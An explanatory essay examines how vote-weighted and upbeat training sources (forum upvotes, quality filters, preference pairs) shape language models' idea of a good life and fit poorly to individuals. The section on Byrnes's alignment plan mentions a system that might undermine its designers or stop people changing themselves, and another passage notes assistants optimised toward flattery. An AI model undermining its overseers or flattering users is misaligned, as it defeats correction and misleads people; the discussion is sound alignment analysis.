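# How popular and positive training sources shape an AI's picture of human flourishing

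## What it means to specify human flourishing from data

People increasingly ask AI systems how to live, such as how to keep up a habit, whether to leave a job, or what to say to an estranged brother. Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text, and their picture of a good life comes from the data their developers gave them. Some researchers have used advice that strangers voted for. *AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected 10,350 requests for advice on personal matters, most of them from the Reddit forum LifeProTips. The requests average 75 words, and each drew about nine answers, which together received about 164 upvotes. Kim and colleagues ranked the answers by votes, trained a small model to predict the ranking, and then used the ranking to train versions of Llama and Mistral, two freely available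 language models, to give advice. Human evaluators found the models' advice more helpful after this training.

Suppose a nurse who works nights asks such a system to help her live well. Its advice will lean towards what readers of LifeProTips upvoted. This may do her no harm, since plenty of good advice is general, but whether it does depends on how closely her life resembles the lives those readers had in mind.

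Before AdvisorQA, *TuringAdvice* (Zellers and colleagues, 2020), a test of language models, also treated the top-scoring advice in a Reddit thread as the most helpful, relying on the wisdom of the crowd. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the top-voted comment on each of 50 posts in a self-discipline forum to represent the best human advice. Teachers, fitness coaches, counsellors and others with experience of giving advice then ranked these comments against replies from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing the sources. They ranked both models' replies above the top-voted comments, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. So the worry about the nurse doesn't depend on the advice being bad by ordinary standards. But the judges were rating advice meant for someone else, and AdvisorQA is a research dataset, so it isn't evidence of how any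 commercial assistant acquired its habits.

### What a life going well would consist in

A person flourishes when their life goes well for them. Philosophers usually call this well-being, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting something else. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its example of something merely useful. What is good for a person can also differ from what is morally good. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, but it may or may not be good for the donor. The encyclopedia also cautions that "flourishing" can suggest that human beings have a natural purpose to fulfil. The word is harmless as long as it leaves open which theory of well-being is right.

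The usual classification of those theories goes back to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), though *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* argues for a more expansive one. A developer would look for different data under each theory.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. Jeremy Bentham measured both by how long they last and how intense they are, so a hedonist training an AI would want hour-by-hour reports of how people felt, in dull weeks as well as memorable ones. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "experience machine" that would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to actually do things, such as write a novel, and not just feel as if they had.

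Desire theorists build on that reaction and hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. Economists took to the theory because choices are easier to measure than pleasures and seem to reveal desires. Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for it every morning. The simplest versions of the theory imply that taking it would improve someone's life, because she would satisfy a strong desire every day, but it is hard to see why she should start. Theorists can handle this case by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole. That doesn't help with a man raised in a monastery who chooses to stay there over becoming a cook or a gardener because he has no conception of either. Some theorists therefore appeal to what a person would want if she were fully informed, which records of past choices don't show.

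Objective-list theorists hold that certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. People have to settle the list by reflective judgement, since data cannot supply it, and only then can anyone check how much of it a given life contains. Critics find the theory élitist, and some defenders reply with a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. A developer who adopted the hybrid would need both the list and information about the individual's reactions.

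Perfectionists hold that things are good for us because they develop or exercise characteristic human capacities. The encyclopedia treats perfectionism as one kind of list theory. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a programme for building AI that actively supports flourishing, counts it as a fourth family and includes courage, compassion and practical wisdom among its examples. A perfectionist needs evidence of what a person has become able to do over years, and a single conversation will show little of that.

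A developer who trains on scores from life-satisfaction surveys may still be taking a side in the dispute. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life-satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from the kind of desire theory that concerns a person's desires about her life as a whole.

An upvote on a piece of advice fits none of these requirements well. It most resembles the economist's revealed choice, but it shows only a reader's choice of a paragraph.

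### Three kinds of preference

Much training data consists of preferences, so it matters which kind they are. Suppose a man watches short videos until two in the morning. His clicks suggest that he wants more videos, which is his revealed preference. On a survey, he says he would like to read more and sleep earlier, which is his stated preference. His considered preference is what he would endorse after reflection, and it may differ from his stated preference. He might conclude that his time watching videos is the only part of the day that belongs to him, and that he mentioned reading because it sounded better.

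Laukkonen and colleagues argue that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, and that an AI assistant optimised for those preferences can work against people's own longer-term goals. They want systems to help people act on the goals they hold on reflection, and they want people to decide for themselves which goals count. This is difficult in practice because developers can easily collect clicks and survey answers, but they can't record what people would conclude from reflection they haven't done.

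### How training gives a model a target

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal settings after each error. To predict what follows "since my father died, Sundays have been", a model must learn a lot about how people live and how they talk about it. After pretraining alone, a model can continue a eulogy or a sales pitch about equally well.

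Post-training turns that model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it to imitate examples of good answers. They then collect preference pairs by showing a person two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. From many such pairs they train a reward model, commonly with the Bradley-Terry formula, to give any answer a single score. Finally, they adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. One variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the pairs themselves. In another, Constitutional AI, a model critiques its own answers using written principles, which replaces much of the human labelling.

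AdvisorQA shows how strongly the choice of training material affects a model's advice at this stage. Kim and colleagues trained Llama and Mistral to imitate forum answers, which made their advice more helpful but less safe. One form of reinforcement learning strengthened both effects. The training set included 1,350 threads from a sister forum devoted to unethical tips, which probably explains much of the loss of safety. Direct preference optimisation restored most of the lost safety.

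Both pretraining and post-training shape what an assistant pursues. Laukkonen and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining drives much of a model's later behaviour, and that dispositions learned from the original text can resurface after developers have tried to train them away. They also report that written principles counteract this fairly well. Popular or cheerful material could therefore influence what an assistant pursues at either stage.

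### Installing the concept directly

Post-training teaches a model about living well bit by bit, through judgements on particular answers. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) describes a more direct route. The plan is for a hypothetical future system that learns roughly as a human brain does, with one part that models the world and another that assigns a good or bad value to each thought. Byrnes considers the plan probably irrelevant to very different kinds of AI, but it is still worth examining closely because it makes "human flourishing", as people use the words, a machine's explicit goal.

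Byrnes gives the analogy of a person who hears someone she idolises say that the moon is wonderful. She comes to value the moon, and then moon posters and lunar missions too, because a thought takes its value from its parts. He would make a machine value human flourishing in the same way.

The designers first train the system until it has a working understanding of the world, including a great deal of human language. By then it will have learned the concept "human flourishing", which it needs to understand people who use the phrase. The designers next find the concept inside the system. They might have it watch YouTube and note which internal units activate when a character says "human flourishing". Then they edit the part that assigns values so that this pattern of activations gets an extremely high value, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero. The system then judges each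 plan by how strongly thinking about it activates the concept.

The edit has to come after the system understands the concept of flourishing but before it is willing and able to undermine its designers. A system that attached no value to recharging its batteries would also probably function badly, so Byrnes suggests letting useful habits regain some value through their connection with flourishing. He concedes that these habits might then compete with flourishing.

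Byrnes has deeper doubts about the concept itself, which he calls "a not-terribly-coherent bundle of pattern-match associations". He finds it very hard to predict what a powerful system would do in its name. The designers may also have picked the wrong units, since units that become active when a character says "human flourishing" might stand for a person saying those words, or for a person saying them in a YouTube video. Before editing anything, Byrnes would look for more evidence of what the units respond to and what they connect to. He has no remedy for the last problem. As the system learns more, or considers plans unlike anything in its experience, it may find that an action fits some of the associations perfectly and violates others. A process that the designers do not control will then determine what the system cares about. In one of his smaller examples, the system stops people from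 changing themselves into something "transhuman", because transhuman flourishing is a poor match for the phrase it learned.

The choice of sources would also affect the loose bundle. A system that learned the phrase mainly from commencement speeches and wellness channels would presumably acquire different associations from one that learned it from diaries and hospice notes. Byrnes does not discuss this effect, and his procedure has no step that would detect it, so the designers could find exactly the right units and still install a lopsided idea.

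Byrnes also considered coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It is what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to deliberate. Byrnes finds this an abstruse philosophical notion, and he chose "human flourishing" because it has a fairly direct grounding in situations that could really occur. He can look at a described situation and say whether it resembles human flourishing. He would have no idea whether it resembles extrapolated volition, since the nearest things to that in his own mind are philosophical blog posts and thought experiments. His argument is about which concept a machine could recognise, and he leaves open which target would be ideal. The drawback of his choice is that it lacks the reflection built into both Yudkowsky's idea and considered preference. A system that recognises a concept by resemblance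 will favour whatever the examples had in common.

By 2025 Byrnes had become more pessimistic about his plan. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he argues that "human flourishing" seems easy to extend to new situations only because people use it largely as a synonym for "good". A person deciding whether some strange future counts as flourishing consults her own moral reactions, which a machine that had only the concept would lack. One commenter disagreed, arguing that models such as Claude already reason about fairly unusual cases with moral intuitions from somewhere, and that much of human morality is itself learned from culture. Byrnes had already argued in the post that a language model's good answers about odd scenarios do not show how it would handle something really new, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. They disagree about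 how much moral judgement a system can learn from text. If the commenter is right that it can learn a great deal, it matters more which text the system is trained on.

### What a model knows and what it aims at

Byrnes's 2025 post distinguishes learning that changes beliefs from learning that changes desires. Learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes what a person believes but not what she wants, while finding a new activity very pleasant gives her a new desire. A rougher version of this distinction applies to language models. A model knows something, in a thin sense, if it can produce and use the information, and its target is whatever its training rewarded. The same internal settings serve for both, so the distinction is less clear than in Byrnes's imagined system, but we can still inspect the training signal.

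In AdvisorQA, Kim and colleagues state that several answers to one question can be valid and that the most helpful one varies from person to person, but they use the forum majority's preference as the standard. They reasonably wanted to avoid having a handful of paid annotators impose their own tastes. Still, when human evaluators compared the top-voted answer with the runner-up, they agreed with the forum only 67 per cent of the time. Training on these threads exposes a model to all the competing answers, and the model learns from the ranking which one to prefer.

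Testing what a model knows about human flourishing is different from testing what it aims for. A chatbot asked whether people differ about the good life will probably explain fluently how they do, which tests only its knowledge. Testing its aims would require asking it the same question on behalf of people who differ in relevant ways and checking whether its advice differs too. The remedies also differ, since a developer can correct ignorance with more varied text, but a model that already knows about the variety and has learned to favour one answer needs a different training signal.

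The claim that popular and positive sources may misfit a particular person then depends on a chain of narrower claims, each of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Popularity weighting happens: developers give some material more influence in training because more people voted for it, linked to it or chose it.
2. Votes, clicks and ratings measure something other than how well anyone's life goes.
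3. Positive sources, meaning material that is favourable or uplifting in tone by selection or by nature, leave out things that matter to a life.
4. A reward model that learns from many people's preference pairs reduces their disagreement to one score.
5. Training against that score exaggerates it, so that the favoured answer crowds out the others by more than the original preferences warrant.
6. The resulting picture has poor individual fit: it does not match what a particular person wants, or how that person's life goes.

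The sixth claim needs its own evidence. Even if the other five are true, the night-shift nurse might still get advice that suits her, provided she wants what most people want on the matters she asks about.

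## How popularity enters training data

Developers can use votes to choose pretraining text and to label which of two answers a model should prefer. Published training recipes show that developers do both, but it is harder to establish how much this shapes a model's idea of a good life, because most of the votes concern links, programming and mathematics.

### Votes as a filter on text

OpenAI's GPT-2 is the best-known early case. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained it on WebText, a new collection of millions of web pages. Raw web crawls are huge but unreliable, and paying people to sort one by hand would have been very expensive, so the developers relied on sorting that Reddit users had already done. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI gathered the links from all Reddit submissions up to December 2017 with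 a score of three or more, removed duplicates, and left out Wikipedia, which it already had separately. It then cleaned the rest with undisclosed rules, which also removed non-English pages.

A score of three is a low threshold. The GPT-2 paper, as quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, treats the score as a sign that other users found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny". Extra votes gave a page no extra weight, since a page with three points and a page with thirty thousand were each included once. The threshold mainly excluded everything that Reddit users hadn't linked to or had ignored, which would include most people's private accounts of their own lives.

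A vote threshold only works on pages that somebody has posted. Later developers worked around this limit by training a classifier, a small model that learns to tell examples of good text from ordinary web text and then scores any page by how closely it resembles the good examples. If those examples come from a forum's top answers, the forum's votes affect whether pages that nobody voted on enter the training data.

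Filters that select text for its resemblance to good examples can also favour some writers over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) studied this by running a replica of the quality filter for GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, on articles from US high-school newspapers. They used each school's ZIP code to relate the filter's results to the local population. They expected schools in wealthier areas to have an advantage, because these schools have more resources and their newspapers read more like the formal, professional prose that a quality filter tends to pass. The same reasoning applies to descriptions of a good life. If two students describe equally happy families, the description that reads more like journalism is more likely to reach the model.

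Open projects still use classifiers of this kind and still include upvoted answers among the good examples. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project to compare ways of building pretraining data, documents a recipe that others have since adopted. Its classifier learned from 400,000 examples, half of them good text and half random web pages. The good half included 100,000 instructions with responses from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection, as well as posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations. The developers paired each post with its top-scoring answer and kept the pair only if the post's score was not negative, the answer scored at least five and the thread had at least three comments. The classifier estimates how likely each web page is to belong with the good examples, and the developers kept the pages that scored above a percentile cut-off.

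*GneissWeb* (2025), a later pretraining dataset, reuses this classifier and adds another, trained on synthetic text and on documents that a language model had rated as highly educational. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a new classifier built on the DataComp-LM pattern. Its positive examples again include OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5, along with two large collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. The ELI5 examples are probably top-voted answers too, since the classifier follows DataComp-LM. The developers then divided their web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, and used the resulting 480 groups to control the model's training mixture.

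In 2025, open pipelines still used forum votes to help define good text, along with chatbot conversations and machine ratings. Closed developers may do something different.

The effect on a model's idea of flourishing is probably modest. ELI5 answers explain how things work, and few of them tell anyone how to live. A classifier can learn from them mostly a clear, orderly way of writing for strangers. If the night-shift nurse from the previous section wrote a web page on how to sleep during the day, it would probably score well. Her online diary of the same months might score badly, although it is the better record of how her life was going. If pages are first sorted by topic, as the Olmo 3 developers do, the diary is not ranked against pages on unrelated subjects, but it would still be ranked against her page on sleep.

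### Votes as labels

Votes have a more direct influence when developers turn them into preference pairs. Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). They wanted reward models that could learn from a few thousand human comparisons, because good comparisons are expensive. So they added an earlier stage that trained the reward model on millions of pairs from public websites.

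Most of the pairs came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score of log2(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, and added 1 if the asker accepted it. Answers with negative votes got −1. To make each pair, they drew two answers to the same question with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better.

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of upvotes adds about one point to an answer's score. An answer with no upvotes scores 0 and an answer with one upvote scores 1, so the two can form a pair. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes can't form a pair because both score 7. Acceptance by the asker is also worth about one doubling, so an accepted answer with 50 upvotes scores 7, the same as an unaccepted answer with 100. The formula therefore gives real weight to the judgment of the asker, the one participant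 whose own problem is at stake, even when many other people vote.

Askell and colleagues also took 1.1 million pairs of comments from Reddit and counted the one with more upvotes as better. They used only forums that they believed had the highest data quality. Many of these cover hobbies or general knowledge, but the list also includes LifeProTips, relationship_advice, socialskills, GetMotivated and UpliftingNews. A reward model trained on the last two learns from both votes and positive sources, because voters there rank comments on material that people posted for its encouraging tone.

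After the extra stage, large models needed fewer human comparisons to learn tasks such as ranking summaries and judging ethical scenarios, although these have little in common with StackExchange. Askell and colleagues got better results when they taught the model to label the higher-voted answer "good" and the lower-voted one "bad", instead of teaching it to rank one above the other. With 500 pairs from the new task, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points on average. Their explanation is that a model which has firmly learned one ranking may have to unlearn it when the next task ranks things by a different standard. If that's right, forum votes reflect a standard that doesn't necessarily match what people want elsewhere.

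### Fifteen million pairs

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Fudan University and the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, took the idea much further. In *WorldPM*, they set out to build "a unified representation of human preferences" from forum votes. For each question, they randomly drew two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labelled the one with more as preferred. They too counted the asker's acceptance, but only as one extra upvote, so it has little effect on popular questions. For example, an accepted answer with 50 net votes loses to one with 52.

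One of the pairs in their training data is close to a question about how to live. A beginner in New York who finds web design interesting wants to earn money from it part time, and asks where to start. The beginner knows about front-end work, the visible part of a website, and doesn't want to learn the server-side languages behind it. The preferred answer, with 11 upvotes, warns that it is naive to expect to avoid server-side code for ever, and suggests looking for small jobs on existing sites. The rejected answer, with 8 upvotes, accepts the beginner's terms and suggests building a portfolio by making pages for family friends and volunteer organisations. The voters may well have been right about the job market, but training on this pair pushes a reward model to favour, on a margin of three votes, the answer that challenges what the asker said they wanted.

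To test whether the size of the vote margin matters, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs that differed by 1–2 votes, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more. They concluded that all four models did about equally well. This was true on most of their tests, but on RewardBench, a mixed test of chat, reasoning and safety, the model trained on the narrowest margins was right 79.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84 to 86 per cent for the others.

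Most StackExchange questions have only one answer, and many answers have no votes. A question with a single answer can't supply a pair of answers to compare, however good that answer is. The training data therefore comes from questions that attracted some attention, and questions about unusual problems are presumably less likely to be among them.

To choose a forum, Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. They also trained one on StackExchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which each model picked the right answer. Guessing would score about 50. For human preferences, "right" means the answer that a user preferred on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' replies.

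| Source of the training pairs | Human preferences | Questions with a correct answer | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 |
| StackExchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 |

Reddit, the forum with the most discussion of relationships and habits, was the worst predictor of what Chatbot Arena users preferred. Wang and colleagues chose StackExchange and collected as many pairs from it as they could, about 15 million. Most come from the programming and mathematics sites, and the rest are spread across more than 170 other sections. The largest published attempt to learn "world preference" from votes was therefore based mainly on people's judgments of answers about code and proofs.

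They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable internal settings) on these pairs and tracked the models' errors on three groups of tests as the amount of training data grew.

In the adversarial tests, one of the two answers has a hidden defect, such as an inserted factual error, or is well written but off the point. Models of every size got steadily better at spotting the flawed answer as they were trained on more votes. On the objective tests, which cover programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and instruction following, the benefit depended on model size. The smallest model learned nothing useful for any of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved on all of them.

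The subjective tests check predictions of which answer a judge preferred when there is no fixed right answer. Wang and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, ratings by trained annotators, and choices by GPT-4 that people had partly checked. Training on more StackExchange votes didn't help at any model size. Errors soon stopped falling, and on some tests they began to rise.

Wang and colleagues think that style explains much of this. Forum voters slightly prefer longer answers, and early in training the models favoured length more strongly than the voters did. A model at that stage picked the winner in 82 per cent of pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57 per cent where the shorter one had. More data improved accuracy on the second group without reducing it on the first, so the models came to rely less on length. Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 still favoured length and formatting,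 so a model that no longer did so scored lower when tested against their judgments. Style hardly affected the ratings of the trained annotators, who followed strict guidelines.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. When they adjusted the scores for length and for formatting such as lists and bold type, the largest model did outperform the 7-billion-parameter model on most subjective tests, but more training data still didn't improve the scores. They leave open why, though they suspect that forum preferences also conflict with the judges' preferences in other ways. They could not control for influences such as emotional preferences and cultural tendencies, which surely matter a good deal in advice about how to live.

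The votes also affected post-training. Wang and colleagues built two reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, starting one of them from WorldPM, and used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The version with WorldPM scored higher on all their internal tests. It scored 64.5 instead of 56.6 on programming and 78.1 instead of 73.5 on creative writing, but gained only about one point on open-ended questions. This is good evidence that forum votes can improve a commercial developer's post-training, though none of the tests measured whether anyone's life went better.

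### What carried over from the mathematics board

Wang and colleagues split StackExchange into its programming site, its mathematics site and everything else, trained a model on each, and found little difference among the three. The model trained only on mathematics matched Chatbot Arena users' preferences as well as the model trained on all of StackExchange. They conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic", meaning that what a model learns about preference in one subject holds in others.

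These results also have a more modest interpretation. People who vote on a mathematics board judge whether a proof is correct, clear and complete. They express no view on whether to leave a job or call an estranged brother, so a model can't learn one from their votes. If those votes predict the preferences in a test as well as votes on everything else do, the predictable part of those preferences must depend on qualities that proofs and chat replies share, most likely correctness, relevance and clarity. Preferences about how to live could vary enormously from person to person without affecting the results.

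The difference between the tests suggests the same thing. Millions of extra votes made the models better at noticing errors and irrelevance, but not at handling cases where judges' tastes mattered. A plateau can have other causes, including careless judging. Wang and colleagues give examples from Chatbot Arena in which the user chose a faulty proof or code that wouldn't run. But they conclude that better results in subjective areas will depend more on better ways of collecting and modelling preferences than on more data of this kind, since "we don't truly understand human preferences ourselves".

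So the tests mostly measure the quality of answers, and none checks whether the best answer changes with the person asking. The nurse would benefit from a model that had learned from StackExchange not to give her false information about sleep. But StackExchange voters have hardly addressed whether she should keep working nights, which is a different kind of question.

Wang and colleagues at first assumed that forum votes were full of noise, and tried to clean them by discarding pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the crowd. This helped a lot with Quora but only slightly with StackExchange. They then split the discarded StackExchange pairs into two groups, by how strongly the reward model had disagreed with the crowd, and trained a model on each. If those votes had been random, both models should have agreed with Chatbot Arena users about 50 per cent of the time. They agreed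 only 37 or 38 per cent of the time, so reversing their choices would have given 62 or 63 per cent, close to the ordinary result. The discarded votes therefore contained as clear a pattern as the others, but in the opposite direction.

They infer that cleaning the data merely imposes the existing reward model's taste, and that developers should treat contradictory votes as genuine preferences. That seems too generous to the discarded votes. On RewardBench, the model trained on the milder disagreements was right 20 per cent of the time and the other 16 per cent. On questions with a known correct answer, the two models scored 36 and 35 per cent, so they had learned to favour features that go with wrong answers. Some of those votes must have been mistakes. The cleaning also discarded pairs because they disagreed with one particular reward model, which by itself would produce a consistent pattern.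 Still, this kind of cleaning removes both mistaken votes and votes for something unusual, because it cannot tell them apart.

### Weighting data towards a chosen target

Developers can give some votes more influence than others. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use a method that learns how much each preference pair should count. They start with a large mixed collection of pairs and a small curated target set that represents what they want the reward model to be good at.

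Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of its errors on all the pairs. Driss and colleagues multiply each pair's error by a weight that starts at one and can't go below zero. They train for a while and measure the error on the target set. Then they calculate how that error would have changed if each pair had counted slightly more or less, raise the weights of the pairs that helped, lower the weights of those that hurt, and continue training. After many rounds, some pairs have a large influence and others have almost none.

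The developers' main collection contains 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. One target set contains 6,796 pairs of answers in science, mathematics and programming, for which qualified annotators or a check of the mathematics determined the better answer. A small reward model trained on equally weighted Arena votes had a log loss of 0.663 on new pairs of this kind, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. When the developers mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, the method recovered most of the lost performance in almost all cases.

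Learning a separate weight for every pair takes a lot of computation, so Driss and colleagues also trained a simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from its text. A rule learned with a half-billion-parameter model still helped when they applied it to models of up to 7 billion parameters and to pairs not used to learn it. A developer could therefore choose a target once and keep applying it to new data for a long time.

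Driss and colleagues present this as a way to reduce "subjective decision-making" about which data is good. That is reasonable in mathematics, where a proof is right or wrong whoever checks it. For advice on how to live, someone still has to make a subjective decision about whose judgements go into the target set, and the weights then apply that decision to the whole collection.

The choice of target set could help or hurt the nurse. If the developers took it from the top answers on LifeProTips, the method would give more influence to Arena votes that agreed with that forum, and popularity would count twice. If they used a few thousand judgements by people who work nights, the same Arena votes might produce a reward model that suited her better than equal weighting would. These predictions are extrapolated from experiments on expert, scientific and programming questions. They also assume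 that the mixed collection contains something useful to night workers, since weighting can't add information that isn't there.

A target set also determines what counts as noise. Driss and colleagues list subjective preferences alongside spam and bot-written responses as things preference data may contain. A preference pair loses influence if it increases the error on the target set, whether it came from a bot or from a person whose life is unlike those of the people who chose the target.

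## What votes, clicks and ratings measure

A developer who labels the higher-voted of two answers as the better one assumes that votes show what people want. That assumption can fail if a small group did most of the voting, or if people followed earlier votes. Clicks have a similar problem, because a person may click on something and regret it an hour later.

### Who casts the votes

Reddit shows a post's score but not who voted for it, so it is hard to tell whose opinions the score reflects. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) got round this by using 1,966,122 votes from users who had chosen to make their voting history public. The votes were on 518,798 posts in 18 forums about politics, science, jokes, gender and sexuality, and teenage life. The most active 10 per cent of users cast 86 per cent of the votes, and 74 per cent of all the votes were upvotes.

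On these figures, the average user in the most active tenth voted about 55 times as often as the average user in the rest. The data covers only users who voted at least once, so it leaves out people who only read. Since every vote counts equally towards a Reddit score, readers who vote often have far more influence on scores than those who rarely or never vote.

The 86 per cent doesn't describe Reddit as a whole. People who make their votes public may not be typical users, and someone who votes all day in a gardening forum would look inactive in these 18 forums. Still, the figure would have to be very wrong for the voting to be close to even.

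The concentration of votes among heavy voters would do little harm if they liked the same things as everyone else. Results from Cura, a system described by He and colleagues, give some reason to doubt that they do. Cura lets a community choose some of its members as "curators" and predicts whether each curator would upvote a new post, based on the post's text, author and forum and on other members' votes. It learns which members tend to vote alike. It predicted votes correctly 81.96 per cent of the time, compared with 65.9 per cent for a simple majority of the votes. Most votes in the data are upvotes, so neither figure means much alone, but the gap between them suggests how much information a developer loses by keeping only the vote total.

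He and colleagues also tried different curators on one forum, r/teenagers. They chose members who were also active in a feminist forum, then members active in a men's rights forum, and so on, and the top posts changed a great deal. The researchers picked these examples to show the contrast, so the typical difference is probably smaller. But all these people already vote in r/teenagers, and its ordinary scores combine their votes in whatever proportions they happen to vote.

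When He and colleagues made every reasonably active member a curator, the posts with over 80 per cent predicted approval included one about recovering from anorexia and a drawing of a dog that had just died. A post asking someone to crush the writer's skull, because of delusions "about everything", had between 20 and 40 per cent. Readers were voting on what they liked to see in the forum, so the lower figure doesn't show that they cared less about how the second writer's life went. A reward model trained on such votes would learn that the first kind of post is better, but the votes wouldn't indicate what it is better for.

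### How much a vote total tells

Hundreds of votes might carry a lot of information even if the voters are unrepresentative. *GuessTheKarma* (Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues, 2018) tested this with an online game that showed players two images posted to the same Reddit forum, along with their titles. Players said which image they preferred and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. The game chose the pairs, so players couldn't seek out images they already liked, and it showed the scores only after they answered. 2,660 people made 20,674 judgements on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair.

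The image with the higher Reddit score was also the majority's favourite in 68 per cent of pairs. The image with more views on Imgur, the site that hosted many of them, was the favourite in 64.7 per cent. Views are roughly equivalent to clicks, and the image with more views also had the higher Reddit score in 86 per cent of pairs.

The majority choice of 50 people is easier to predict than the choice of one person. Individual players preferred the higher-scoring image only 54 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. When asked to guess which image had won on Reddit, they were right 60.6 per cent of the time, so they had some sense of what was popular but didn't entirely share that taste. An assistant that learned from the scores would learn what was popular, which in this case was nearly useless for predicting what one particular person liked.

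In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) used the same data to express the value of a vote total as a number of people, a measure they call rater equivalence. For example, a researcher could predict which of two photographs a stranger will prefer by looking up the photographs' Reddit scores or by asking a few other people which they prefer. The rater equivalence of the scores is the number of people the researcher would have to ask to predict the stranger's choice equally well.

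To calculate it, Resnick and colleagues set aside one player's judgement on a pair to predict. They drew a small panel from the other players and turned its judgements into a probability that the first player would choose the left-hand image. They scored this probability with cross-entropy, which gives better scores for higher probabilities on the actual choice and very poor scores for confident mistakes. They repeated this for many draws and panel sizes and plotted a curve, which rises as the panel grows. Then they scored Reddit's predictions in the same way and found the point on the curve with the same score.

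Reddit's votes predicted which images another person would prefer only as well as a poll of 2.39 people would have, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes.

The figure depends on how one combines the panel's answers. One person picking the left-hand image doesn't make it almost certain that the next person will too, so Resnick and colleagues based their prediction on how often that happened across the other pairs. A cruder method uses the share of the panel that chose an image as the probability, which is very overconfident with small panels. With that method, it takes 11.41 people to match Reddit. Resnick and colleagues prefer the lower number, because combining a panel's answers badly makes any rival look good. For comparison, they estimated that a program for detecting personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was worth 7.63 people, and one for judging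 the credibility of news events was worth about half a person.

This was a hard test for Reddit, though. Resnick and colleagues considered only which image was ahead, so a lead of ten votes counted the same as a lead of ten thousand. Early players complained that pairs in which neither image had done well were impossible to judge, so Glenski and colleagues left those out, which left mostly pairs with fairly similar scores. The players came largely from a forum about web games and saw the images months or years after they first appeared. The two papers also share data and two authors, so they aren't independent. The figure of 2.39 is therefore a poor estimate of the information in a full vote score, but it is a good reason to be cautious about labels that record only which of two popular things came out ahead.

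### How votes attract votes

Thousands of votes can contain little information, partly because people don't vote independently. Voters see a post's current score, and sites show high-scoring posts to more people.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, measured the effect by running the same market several times. They recruited 14,341 people, most of them from a site popular with American teenagers, to a website with 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it from one to five stars and download it. Some saw only the band and song names. The site randomly assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw each song's download count. Each world started with no downloads and kept its own counts. If the songs' qualities alone decided what became popular, the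 eight worlds should have ended up much the same, apart from chance differences in who had joined them.

They ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people in each world and twice as many choosing independently. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in random order on a grid, so the download counts were the only hint about what others liked. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top.

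Salganik and colleagues measured inequality, or how far downloads concentrated on a few songs. In both runs, all eight worlds were more unequal than the group that chose independently, and the ranked column increased the inequality further. They also measured unpredictability by averaging the difference in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. If a song took 10 per cent of the downloads in one world and 2 per cent in another, that pair's difference would be 8 percentage points. Seeing other people's choices raised unpredictability too, and the ranked column raised it further.

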